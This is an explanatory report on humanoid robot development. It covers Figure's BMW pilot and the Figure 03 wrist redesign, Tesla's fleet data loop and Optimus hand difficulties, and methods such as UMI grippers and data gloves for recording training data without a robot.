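In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. In the *Fortune* article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, Del Rey (2025) reported that a BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, told him only one Figure robot worked at the plant at a time, and that it practised outside production hours. In March the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing one job. At the end of that month Adcock posted a video of a robot loading parts on the working line while a second one stood idle beside it. BMW referred questions about the discrepancy to Adcock, and Figure did not answer them before the article appeared.

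Adcock responded by accusing *Fortune* of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and said Figure's lawyers would pursue every available remedy, including defamation claims, according to The Mimic, a small robotics site. The site adds that no lawsuit has surfaced. The TechCrunch article *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) also reported the threat to sue.

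Figure's later numbers fit BMW's description better than they fit Adcock's. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. That matches the "six months of daily runtime" that Figure mentions in its section on hardware. Two robots working side by side through every shift would have logged the same hours in about 12 weeks. Assembly Magazine reports that the pilot used two robots, but they could have taken turns.

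Production work began in March at the earliest, and Figure was already retiring the robots in November, so an 11-month deployment must include a lot of practice outside production hours. BMW Group says the deployment lasted ten months and doesn't explain the difference.

The deployment was still real work on a live production line. BMW confirms the figures for hours, parts and cars, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Revealing Humanoid Robots*, a trade article sceptical of much of the hype about humanoids, calls the deployment "a genuine production programme". But the experience behind the redesign was about half a year of one robot's shifts on one task, which is limited evidence about reliability.

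### The forearm

Figure says its robots had few hardware failures at BMW, most often in the forearm. It gives no counts and doesn't identify the component that broke, but it explains why the forearm is difficult and describes the parts it later removed, which is enough to reconstruct the problem.

The wrist has to move in three independent ways, and the motors and electronics for this have to fit in a forearm about the size of a human's. The motors give off heat, which has little room to escape in such a tight space, and hot electronics tend to wear out sooner.

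Figure 02 also had a circuit board in the forearm that passed signals between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors. The board took up space and produced some heat. Every command to the wrist went through it, so a fault there could disable the wrist even if its motors still worked. Some of the wiring was dynamic cabling, meaning cables that bend when the joint moves. Repeated bending can eventually break a wire or loosen a connector, and a robot that picks up tens of thousands of parts bends its wrists at least that often.

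For Figure 03, the next robot, Figure removed both the board and the moving cables:

```
Figure 02:  main computer → relay board in the forearm → wrist motors
Figure 03:  main computer → motor controller in each wrist
```

Removing the board leaves one less part that can fail and less to cool. Figure says the change reduces complexity, improves reliability and simplifies heat management. It doesn't say how signals now cross the moving joint, though something still has to carry them. The motors and their controllers also remain inside a cramped forearm, so the redesign removes only some causes of failure.

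This fault needed a hardware change because no policy can learn to control a wrist that receives no commands. Tesla has also had trouble with the hands of its humanoid, Optimus, and the forearm may be one of the hardest parts of a humanoid to build well.

Figure describes changes to its robot's hardware, whereas with Scanford, the library robot, only the model changed. Figure's account of the deployment does not mention Helix, its own VLA, or report retraining a policy on recordings from the plant. BMW Group says only that motions trained in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than it had expected.

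### Hardware built around Helix

Most of what is new in Figure 03 did not come from the BMW deployment. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Figure 03*, Figure says it built the robot around the single goal of making Helix work. It gives separate reasons for the changes that make the robot suitable for homes and cheap to manufacture.

| Change in Figure 03 | Reason Figure gives |
|---|---|
| Main cameras with twice the frame rate, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider view | Helix needs denser, steadier images |
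| A camera in each palm | Helix can see an object when the main cameras can't |
| Softer fingertips with touch sensors that register 3 grams | Helix can tell a firm grip from the start of a slip |
| Wireless data upload at 10 gigabits a second | The whole fleet can send recordings for training |
| Casting, moulding and stamping in place of most machining | Lower cost and higher volume |
| Foam padding, washable textiles and 9% less mass | Safety and convenience in homes |
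| Wrist without a relay board or moving cables | Reliability, after the failures at BMW |

The camera changes follow from closed-loop control. An image that reaches the model late shows the hand's earlier position. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels 5 millimetres in a hundredth of a second, which is the entire tolerance of the BMW task. Cutting the delay therefore improves precision even if the model stays the same.

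The palm cameras show what the hand hides from the head cameras as it closes on an object or reaches into a cabinet, much as a new camera angle would in the drawer example. The touch sensors measure what a camera can't easily capture, such as how hard the fingertips are pressing. Figure says it developed its own touch sensors because those on the market couldn't withstand real use. This fits the rule proposed by Galbot's Wang He, to take over only the parts that others do badly.

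The upload link makes Figure 02's successor useful for collecting training data as well as for doing work. At its full rate, the link could send a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes. The robot charges wirelessly through its feet, so it can recharge and upload its recordings while standing on a dock between shifts.

Figure cut the number of parts and assembly steps, and moved from machining parts individually to making them with moulds and dies. The first production line at its factory, BotQ, is designed for up to 12,000 robots a year. According to Adcock in Koetsier (2026), *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by November 2026, at a unit cost 90% below its predecessor's. Figure doesn't cite Helix's needs as a reason for the new manufacturing methods, but cheaper robots would help Helix indirectly, since a larger fleet can collect more data.

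The new methods may also make later corrections more expensive. Engineers can often change a machined part by editing the cutting program, but changing a moulded part can mean paying for a new mould. The next forearm problem will be cheaper to fix if Figure finds it before ordering the tooling. Fitting a dataset to one particular hand carries the same risk of committing too early.

Figure later updated its model to use the new hardware. Its *Introducing Helix 02* explains that the original Helix controlled only the robot's upper body, using images and joint positions. Helix 02 controls everything from the legs to the individual fingers, and also takes input from the palm cameras and fingertip sensors. Figure trained the model's lowest layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with varied conditions so that the result would transfer to real robots.

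This is a fairly pure example of co-design, because Figure chose the sensors for the model and then extended the model to use them. The approach also had its usual drawback, because Figure 02 had neither palm cameras nor these touch sensors, so the recordings from BMW lack both signals.

### How much of the redesign came from the factory

The forearm is the only design change that Figure traces to the BMW plant, and the timing makes a larger influence unlikely. Figure nevertheless concludes that every hour on the line, every part loaded and every logged intervention shaped how it designed and built its robots.

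Figure unveiled Figure 03 in October 2025, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) described it as a ground-up redesign. Figure called building the supply chain a year-long effort, which would put its start in about autumn 2024. By then its robots had done a trial of a few weeks at Spartanburg, and production work was still months away. Much of the new robot must therefore have been in design before the daily shifts began. That left roughly six months before the unveiling, which seems feasible for changing the wrist electronics but much less so for redesigning the whole body.

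The launch announcement also casts some doubt on the claim. In it, Figure discussed cameras, fingertips, batteries, speakers and clothing at length but mentioned neither BMW nor the wrist. An announcement aimed at homes might well skip the wiring, so the omission is not strong evidence against the claim. But Figure explained what the forearm had taught it about building its next robot only a month later, in the article celebrating the deployment.

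There are reasons to believe the narrower claim. Companies rarely name their least reliable part voluntarily, and Figure's explanation is specific enough to check by opening the two forearms. The remedy also fits the fault. However, Figure admitted the weakness only when it had a replacement to promote, so the admission did it little harm. Its engineers could also have found the same fault in the laboratory by wearing out the other Figure 02 robots they had there.

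BMW's account can't settle the question. It doesn't mention the forearm, and the lessons it reports concern BMW's own side of the work, such as involving IT, occupational safety, production management and logistics staff early, and connecting the robot to existing systems through standard interfaces. BMW chose the body shop because the staff there had long experience with automation. It says the pilot delivered "measurable added value" but publishes no measurements.

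What Figure would need to publish is the number of wrist failures per hour for each design. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old forearm failed five times in 1,250 hours, or once every 250 hours. If failures come at random at a steady rate, a new wrist that is no better has the following chance of running *T* hours without one:

```
P(no failure in T hours)  =  e^(−T/250)
P(no failure in 750 hours)  =  e^(−3)  ≈  5%
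```

So about 750 hours without a failure would be good evidence of improvement, and a fleet of 1,000 robots could log that much in under an hour. Worn cables are harder to test for because they break only after the same joint has bent many times. A thousand new robots working for an hour each would reveal almost nothing about them, so some robots would have to work for months. Figure 03 has been around long enough for Figure to have run such a test, but as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) noted in December, the company has published few numbers from any deployment.

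### Spartanburg and Leipzig in 2026

Figure 03 went to Spartanburg in June 2026 to do a different job. BMW Group (2026) announced that the robot would sort parts for the assembly line, a task called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley in the order the line needs them. A small automated train or transport robot then takes the trolley away.

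Sequencing demands more of the new hardware than loading a fixture does. Figure explains in *F.03 Arrives at BMW* that the parts may have shifted, turned or partly covered one another, so the robot has to look and correct its movements as it goes. It also has to grasp with both hands while it moves its feet, and then pull a heavy metal cart. Helix 02 controls all of this. Figure calls the work a first demonstration and gives no success rate, speed or number of interventions.

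Because Figure 03 was given a different task instead of returning to the welding fixture, its wrist failures and cycle times also cannot be compared directly with those of Figure 02.

BMW Group says the new project is based on findings from the first. In the same release, Adcock lists features including soft materials, wireless charging, better audio, touch sensors and palm cameras, but Figure has not attributed any of these to its work in the body shop. The new project offers better evidence of feedback from the plant, because Figure is developing the robot at Spartanburg and at its own site in parallel. BMW's spokesperson told Automotive Logistics, in *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, that the project aims to validate the application and gather experience, and gave no target for the number of robots.

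Battery life now limits uptime. Figure 03 can work for four to five hours on a charge, so covering a ten-hour shift requires either long breaks or a second robot that takes over while the first recharges. Figure also planned to use its robots on its own production line at BotQ during 2026, where its engineers could see a failure the same day without asking a customer for the data.

In Leipzig, BMW is testing AEON, a robot made by the robotics arm of the Swedish technology group Hexagon. Its two legs end in wheels, so it can roll across flat floors faster than it could walk and still step when needed, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026). Its body accepts different hands, grippers and scanning tools. It had to pass a paper assessment and a laboratory test on real BMW tasks before its first trial in the plant in December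 2025. In June 2026, BMW started the pilot phase in battery assembly and component manufacturing, dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) reported. BMW was already preparing for wider use, according to *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) in the Saxon newspaper Freie Presse.

BMW is thus trying two different robot bodies without committing to either. Wheels avoid most of the foot-placement problem that Figure had to solve in the body shop, though they may be less useful where a robot has to step around a cart. The two robots do different jobs in different plants, so BMW's trials don't show which body is better.

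According to Koetsier, Adcock said in early November 2026 that the design of Figure 04 was complete, including a new hand with far more motors. By then, Figure 03 had been at Spartanburg for just over four months. The new design has again overlapped with the deployment that is supposed to inform it, and the fix for any wrist fault that takes more than four months of factory work to appear will have to wait for a revision of Figure 04 or for the robot after it.

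## Tesla's car fleet and the hands of its Optimus robot

Figure could learn about its robot's forearm at BMW because the robot was already good enough to work a shift. Tesla's cars did not have to drive themselves before they could collect data, because customers bought them to drive and the recordings were a by-product. According to 数智前线, robot developers who point to Tesla's fleet conclude that real-world data matter and that only deployment can supply them. Tesla is now trying to collect data through deployment with its humanoid robot, Optimus, whose hands are not finished.

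### How the cars supply training data

In the customer version of Tesla's driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. A recording of a person driving is a demonstration, and a recording of a person taking over from the software is an intervention. Customers produce both kinds of recording in cars they paid for.

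The fleet records far more data than Tesla could use, so the company has to be selective. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision work until 2022, explained the selection method to investors in 2019 and at a research conference in 2021. It worked roughly as follows.

1. Engineers find a weakness. In one example from 2019, the software saw a car with a bicycle on its rear rack as two separate vehicles.
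2. They ask the fleet for similar scenes, and cars that come across one send a recording.
3. People label the recordings, or software does it with hindsight. To teach the model to predict when a car will cut in from the next lane, nobody has to label anything, because a few seconds later the recording shows whether the car did.
4. The retrained model runs in customers' cars in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling anything. The cars report the cases where it was wrong.
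5. Those cases join the training data, and the cycle repeats.

By 2021 Tesla had written 221 triggers, rules that made a car save a clip when, for instance, its camera and radar gave conflicting readings of another vehicle. Seven rounds of shadow mode had produced about a million ten-second clips.

Shadow mode is an easy way to test a model before release, but it can't show whether the model's errors would compound, because the model's choices never move the car. To find that out, Tesla has to let the model drive, first in a simulator and then on the road. Musk described both on the October 2025 earnings call, recorded in AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tesla trained its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator that generates realistic video. It released version 14.1 to drivers who had opted in to early software, and Musk advised most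 others to wait for 14.2, because Tesla had put safety ahead of comfort in the first release of a new design.

As another check, Musk expected Tesla to keep a safety driver or attendant in its robotaxis for about three months in each new city, since one bad trip in 10,000 would be a serious problem. Ruling out a failure rate that high, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 trips without a failure. A company with a few test cars would need a long time to make that many trips.

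Tesla customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD by October 2025, according to Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software. A year later the system had 1.74 million active subscriptions, up 67% from the year before, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

Even this loop slows down when the hardware changes. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, has no steering wheel or pedals. Musk told investors in July 2026 that Tesla needed driving data specific to the Cybercab's chassis before it could put many on the road, and was collecting the data with Cybercabs refitted with a wheel and pedals. Tesla needed this data despite already having millions of other cars on the road. Older Teslas have computers too weak for the newest model, so the company planned a "light" version of FSD 14 for them.

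### Why a robot fleet can't start the same way

A car is useful without self-driving software, but a humanoid robot without a good policy is expensive and needs supervision. Few customers therefore have a reason to buy one, and without customers there is no fleet to collect data. A factory could have people control the robots remotely, but it would then be paying for both a robot and an operator to do one person's work.

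Film of factory workers is also harder to train on than driving data. A driver and the driving software use the same controls, so recorded steering is already in the form the model has to produce. A worker's hand has different joints from Optimus's, and film shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or which motor commands would have the same effect. Most of a factory robot's work also involves contact with objects, which a good driver avoids.

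In October 2025 Musk said that most of the real-world intelligence developed for the car transfers to Optimus. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later he told investors that to get the training data "we actually need to make a lot of Optimi". Both statements can be true. When he made the first, Optimus robots were already walking around Tesla's engineering offices in Palo Alto day and night and could lead a visitor to a meeting room, a job that is a lot like driving and hardly needs hands, but nothing the cars recorded would teach a robot to plug in a connector.

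Tesla's substitute for a customer fleet is what it calls the Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks and learn from the results. If each robot practised for 20 hours a day, together they would accumulate 200,000 to 400,000 hours daily, about as long as it takes to drive 6 to 12 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

```
cars:     6 billion miles / 30 mph    =  200 million hours
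academy:  20,000 robots × 20 hours    =  400,000 hours a day
          200 million / 400,000       =  500 days
```

So the academy could match those hours of driving in less than a year and a half. But Tesla would have to pay for every robot, repair and hour of supervision, whereas car buyers covered most of those costs for the cars. The robots would also have to keep working 20 hours a day, which depends on their hands.

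### Why hands are hard

Musk said in October 2025 that the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined. Most of the actuators that move the fingers sit in the forearm, as the muscles do in a person. This makes room for more of them, but their force has to cross the wrist. To carry it across, designers often use tendon-like cables, which can stretch, rub and change tension as the wrist bends.

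Small motors are also weak. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its volume to an eighth and its turning force to about an eighth. To press equally hard with the fingertip, the hand then needs about eight times as much gearing. More gearing adds friction, puts more load on small teeth, and makes it harder to sense through the motor how firmly the finger is pressing. On the October 2026 earnings call, a Tesla engineer named custom gears and the hand itself as remaining reliability concerns (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

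Heat makes this worse. A motor holding a cup in place does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it draws turns into heat. Grip force rises roughly in proportion to the current, but heat rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces about four times the heat. Figure had the same problem in its robot's cramped forearm.

Wear is another problem for the hands. A robot that grasps something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand 216,000 times in 30 days. Musk said that Tesla still had to make sure the robot did not wear out after a month of use. Fingers have to be soft to handle delicate objects, but soft materials wear quickly and, unlike skin, do not heal.

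The more actuators a robot's hands have, the more reliable each one must be. Suppose each hand has 20 actuators and each actuator independently has a 99% chance of lasting a month. The chance that all 40 last the month is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the robots would have a fault in their hands every month.

A robot hand's touch sensors sit in the surface that wears out first. Instead of building the sensors into the hand, Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that workers can swap quickly, according to a September 2026 report in *The Information* summarised in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). This is a sensible design because workers could replace worn sensors without repairing the hand. But a new glove may sit a little differently or give slightly different readings, and the policy would have to cope with that.

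### The targets and what Tesla built

Optimus's hardware has repeatedly lagged behind Musk's forecasts. The first two forecasts in this table come from Tangermann, and the others from the earnings calls.

| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,000 to a couple of thousand robots at work in Tesla's factories by 2025 | In September 2026 Tesla was reportedly still using most of its robots for testing and data collection |
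| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, many of them doing useful things | Output reportedly reached several hundred a week only in August 2026 |
| October 2025 | Production starting towards the end of 2026 | Early production had begun by October 2026 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027 | Still to come |

Tesla also planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. By October 2025, according to longportapp.cn, press reports said that Musk had dropped the 2025 target, mainly because of the hand's design. Musk did not discuss the target on that month's call, but his comments about the hand are consistent with the reports. When an analyst asked how Tesla could start production with so much work left on dexterity, Musk replied that Tesla would not freeze the design even when production started, because it finds out only late in the process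 that some parts are hard to make.

In January 2026 Tesla promised to unveil a third-generation Optimus in the first quarter. Hawkins, in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, quotes Tesla as saying the robot was "meant for mass production" and would have "our latest hand design". Tesla planned to build it in Fremont, California, in place of the Model S and X cars. In July Musk still described human-level dexterity as something Optimus would have in the future.

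Accounts differ on when production began. PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) reported in July that Optimus had moved into production, while Musk said on the call that production would start soon. Tesla was probably building small numbers before the main line opened. Tangermann puts output at a few dozen in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* describes a roughly tenfold rise, so the few dozen must also be a weekly figure.

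Musk said that by October 2026 Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line designed to build a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. In early December, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* still listed Optimus as shipping in 2027.

Tesla confirms that the hand is the main hardware problem, that the gears and durability still need work, and that parts of the design are still changing. *The Information*, not Tesla, reported the weekly output, the trouble assembling hands reliably and the sensing glove. The two accounts are consistent, which makes the reporting more credible, although a company may publicly admit only what the press has already found.

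Tesla blames the delays mainly on how new the parts are. Carmakers can buy wheels and mirrors from existing suppliers, but Musk says no supply chain exists for humanoids, so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself. Production then moves only as fast as the slowest of about 10,000 items. Musk overstates the lack of suppliers a little, since specialists such as LinkerBot already sell robot hands. But a million robots a year need two million hands, and no supplier is close to making that many. The missing supply chain explains a slow start to production much better than it explains fingers that wear out, which would be a problem at any production volume.

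### How an unfinished hand delays training

Tesla has changed how it collects data for Optimus while developing the robot's hand. Workers used to wear suits that recorded their movements, and some were reluctant to train a robot meant to replace them, according to *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus* (Rochefort, 2026). In August 2025, Business Insider reported that Tesla was moving from the suits and teleoperation to filming people at work. In October 2026, Business Insider reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that trainers at Fremont were wearing helmets fitted with cameras.

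Tesla's Elluswamy said in July 2026 that Optimus would learn from watching factory workers and from internet video, and that a dedicated team would add a fairly small number of high-quality demonstrations for post-training. Robots practising in the academy would then close what he called minor gaps between the robot's body and a human's. Tesla's plant at Grünheide, near Berlin, has collected data for Optimus since August, as MOZ's *Tesla in Grünheide* reported. In late October Tesla was advertising for a night-shift supervisor of data collection at Fremont, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Optimus招数据岗确认* (2026).

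Filming people makes sense because Tesla keeps changing its robot's hand. Recordings of human hands stay useful when Tesla moves a motor or replaces a gear, though the software that translates them into robot movements has to change. Demonstrations recorded on the robot itself go out of date much faster. Tesla hasn't said this is why it switched to filming people, and cost alone would be reason enough.

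The hand slows the learning of skills that video cannot teach. A policy has to learn how this particular hand slips and how far its fingers give under load, and it can learn this only through trial and error on the robot itself. The academy therefore needs durable hands. If each hand lasted a month, 10,000 robots would use up 20,000 hands a month, roughly twenty times LinkerBot's monthly shipments.

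Tesla also has to decide when to build the academy's robots. It was making several hundred a week in August and reportedly hoped to pass 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. Even at 1,000 a week, the academy would take 10 to 20 weeks to fill. It would be very large by industry standards, since all humanoid makers together shipped about 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. If Tesla keeps changing the hand during those months, the academy will contain several versions of it, and data from the oldest will be the least useful. If Tesla waits for a final hand, it will have no practice data for the model in the meantime. Musk has chosen to build now, and Tesla can afford the waste better than a start-up could.

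Optimus's AI may be lagging as well as its hand. According to Tangermann's summary, the robots can still take days to learn basic tasks, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Musk also says that Tesla is working through problems with the AI architecture. Tesla has no obvious lead in robot data either, as the Chinese company 千寻智能 (Spirit AI) told 数智前线 that it planned to collect a million hours in 2026.

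A fairly simple test can show whether the hand or the policy is causing a failure. A skilled person controls the robot remotely and attempts the task that the policy fails. If the person succeeds, the hand is good enough for that task and the policy is at fault. If the person also fails, the cause is more likely to be the hand, its sensors or the remote-control equipment. Running this test on a few dozen factory tasks would show how much of the delay a better hand could remove, and repeating it after a month's use would also measure wear.

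Tesla designed AI5, its next chip for cars and robots, closely around its software. Musk said in October 2025 that the engineers had removed a conventional graphics processor and an image processor that Tesla's models did not need. They could do that because they knew exactly which models the chip would run. The engineers designing the Optimus hand don't yet know exactly what the hand must do for the model that will control it, because that model is still being trained. Tesla plans to put AI5 into Optimus around April 2027, some months before Musk expects to have solved the problems with the hand.

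## Training data recorded without a robot

A company whose robot is unfinished can collect training data by recording people at work, as Tesla does. The hard part is using software to turn those recordings into movements for a particular robot arm and hand.

This conversion is easiest to see with hand-held grippers, because the person holds nearly the same tool as the robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute, introduced the best-known one, UMI. Many newer recorders copy its design.

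### From a person's hand to a robot's arm

UMI is a pair of soft, 3D-printed fingers that a person opens and closes with a trigger, with a GoPro camera fixed to them. The printed parts cost $73, and the camera and its accessories $298. The researchers mounted the same fingers and camera on the robot in the same relative positions, so its camera images look almost the same as those the person recorded. A fisheye lens captures the surroundings. A policy for setting an espresso cup on its saucer succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with the full fisheye view, but in only 11 of 20 with images cropped to roughly the view of a phone camera.

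Software recovers the gripper's path by comparing video frames to work out how the camera moved. In video alone, a small movement past a near object can look the same as a large one past a distant object, and fast movements blur the picture, so the software also uses the GoPro's motion sensors. At each new location, the person first films the surroundings to make a map, and the software then places every demonstration within it. The average error, measured against a motion-capture system, was 6.1 millimetres and 3.5 degrees. The position error is more than the 5 millimetres allowed at BMW's welding fixture, though a policy that uses wrist-camera images of the object can correct some of the error as the robot moves.

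A position in that map means nothing to a robot standing somewhere else. Chi and colleagues therefore describe each later pose (position and orientation) relative to the gripper's pose at the moment when the policy makes its prediction:

```
training target  =  (pose now)⁻¹ × (pose at later time t)
robot's command  =  (robot gripper's pose now) × (training target)
```

Each pose is a matrix, and multiplying by the inverse of the starting pose removes the map's coordinates. If the person's hand moved 10 centimetres forward and turned 30 degrees, the robot's gripper makes the same movement from wherever it is.

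Two alternatives did worse on the cup task. A policy using absolute positions, which require knowing exactly where the robot stands in the map, succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. A policy that described each step relative to the previous one succeeded in 16 of 20. Its errors add up, so going one millimetre too far at each of 16 steps leaves it 16 millimetres off.

Timing causes another mismatch. In a UMI recording, the picture, position and grip width all line up in time, but a robot receives its images late and moves late. Suppose an image takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, the policy takes 120 to compute, and the arm needs 100 to reach a commanded position. The policy outputs positions for 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds after the image was taken, and so on. The arm can't reach a new position until 320 milliseconds after the image was taken, so the software discards the first four positions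 and sends the fifth 100 milliseconds early. Chi and colleagues tested this correction by having the robot throw objects into bins beyond its reach. The robot hit the right bin with 105 of 120 objects, compared with 69 when it used the same policy without the correction.

Finally, the software uses the robot's joints and the planned position of its base to calculate whether the arm could follow each recorded path, and discards the paths it couldn't. Developers have to repeat this filtering for every new robot. The researchers also ran the cup policy on a second make of arm, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Both failures happened because a joint reached its limit, which a different mounting position would have avoided.

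All this makes it easy to record in many places. In 12 person-hours, three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations of the cup task at 30 locations, including homes, restaurants and outdoor spots. A policy trained on these recordings succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two places missing from the training data, one of them the wet top of a black water fountain. A policy with the same pretrained vision model but trained only on laboratory recordings failed in all 20 of its attempts there, and the arm did not move towards the cup.

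### Four ways to record a task

Teleoperation needs none of this conversion because it records the robot's own movements. But as Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, it requires paying for a robot and an operator, and remote control is clumsy and often doesn't let the operator feel the object. *FastUMI-100K* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adds that teleoperated movements tend not to be smooth.

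| Method | Equipment | Precision | Touch | Robots that can use the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and its controls | Exact for that robot | The robot's sensors can record it, but the operator often feels nothing | Mainly the same model |
| Hand-held gripper | About $370 for UMI | About 6 mm and 3.5° for UMI | Only hints of grip force in UMI; some newer devices add sensors | Arms with a matching gripper and camera |
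| Glove | About $200 for Sunday's | Can follow individual fingers | Possible if the glove has sensors | Robots with a similar hand |
| Head-camera video | A small camera | Software estimates hand positions from images | None | Many in principle, after the most conversion |

Claims about cost vary widely. Sunday Robotics, the American start-up with the three-fingered gripper, claimed a hundredfold advantage, $200 for its glove against $20,000 for teleoperation, in a launch thread reposted on OKX, a cryptocurrency site. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing told 申, in *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻*, that recording without a robot usually halves the cost and sometimes brings it below a third. Both can be right, because Sunday compared equipment and somebody still has to do the recording. As an illustration, suppose that both kinds of equipment last 2,000 hours and a worker costs $20 an hour:

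```
teleoperation:  $20,000 / 2,000 + $20  =  $30.00 an hour
glove:          $200 / 2,000 + $20     =  $20.10 an hour
```

Equipment that is 100 times cheaper cuts the hourly cost by only a third, but recording faster can save more. On the cup task, a person using UMI recorded demonstrations more than three times as fast as when controlling a robot with a 3D mouse. At that speed, the cost per demonstration would fall by almost 80%. The saving would be smaller compared with better control equipment, because a 3D mouse is a slow way to control a robot.

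Touch is harder to improve. UMI records how far its soft fingers give, which indicates roughly how hard the person is gripping. Several successors add touch sensors, and *RUMI* (2026), whose gripper matches a commercial robot gripper, gives the user haptic feedback. In 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, Lian He of the simulation company Lightwheel said that sensors may drift with use and that an object feels different through a glove than it does to a bare hand or a robot's finger. Guo Junliang, who leads pretraining at Spirit AI, thought that recording equipment was limiting progress on touch more than models were. The touch dataset he gave as an example contains about 3,000 hours, far less than the video collections.

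Of the data recorded without a robot, video differs most from robot data, but models can learn to overcome part of the difference themselves. When Physical Intelligence added video from people's head cameras to the fine-tuning data for π0.5, performance roughly doubled on four tests whose settings appeared only in the human video. The company used no special mechanism to translate between human and robot. Since π0.5 had already trained on a lot of robot data, the result doesn't show that human video alone would be enough.

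### Sunday's matching glove and hand

Cheng Chi, the lead author of the UMI paper, later founded Sunday with Tony Zhao, who had helped develop the imitation model ACT. UMI had avoided the mismatch between human and robot hands by giving the person a simple gripper. Sunday wanted a more capable robot hand, so it designed the hand and the recording device together.

Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes a compromise between a glove that a person could work in comfortably and a matching robot hand that was practical to manufacture. Sunday gave up on fully copying the human hand and concentrated on gripping a wide range of objects, using tools, and manipulating things like handles and strings. The glove and the hand of its robot, Memo, have the same geometry and sensor layout, so a finger movement in the glove corresponds directly to one on the robot.

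The rest of the human body still differs from Memo's. People vary in height and arm length, and the camera films a human arm where Memo's camera would film a robot arm. Software called Skill Transform adjusts both the movements and the pictures until they look like a recording from the robot. Sunday says this conversion succeeds 90% of the time.

Sunday co-designed its glove and its robot, Memo, so a change to Memo's fingers would also require a new glove. The company spent more than a year building the glove, software and robot before training its first large model. By July 2026 it had sent gloves to more than 2,000 paid workers recording in about 500 homes, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). Changing the hand would now mean replacing thousands of gloves.

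ACT-1, the model Sunday announced in November 2025, trained without any teleoperated data. In videos it cleared tables and loaded dishwashers in rented homes that it had not trained in, though Sunday gave it a 3D map of each home. The announcement included no success rates. Sunday later reported that its robot, Memo, running the successor model ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes that were new to it, using the same version of the model throughout. Sunday had first trained the model further on selected laboratory data until it reached 99% success there. Sunday chose the chore and the homes and measured the results itself.

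The result shows that a model trained largely on glove recordings can become reliable at one chore. How much the matching shapes contributed is unclear, because Sunday did not compare the glove with one that matches Memo less closely.

### Generalist's half a million hours

Generalist AI, a Californian start-up, has focused mainly on collecting large amounts of data. Its workers do manual tasks while wearing pincers called "data hands", which record small movements and images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports that Generalist trained its first large model, GEN-0, on more than 270,000 hours of such handling.

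The company says that GEN-0 follows a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of data or the size of a model and how well it performs. Language-model developers use scaling laws to estimate what a larger training run will achieve before they pay for it. Generalist also found that models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while larger ones kept improving.

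If that is right, a small model can be the limiting part even when the recordings are good. The threshold probably depends on Generalist's data and design, so 7 billion won't necessarily apply to other developers' models.

GEN-1 followed five months later, trained from scratch on half a million hours of data. The Robot Report wrote that it reached a 99% success rate on tasks where earlier models had averaged 64%, but still needed about an hour of robot data for each result. Generalist AI says GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks".

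### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure has tried to learn from people without a robot, and it tested whether this made a difference. The company first tried buying data, but *Introducing Index* says that vendors could not provide enough volume, variety or quality. Figure then built Index, an app that pays people to upload videos of themselves doing chores and other work. By the time Figure made the app public, 264,000 people had downloaded it and earned $15 million for more than 16 million videos, or a little under a dollar per video.

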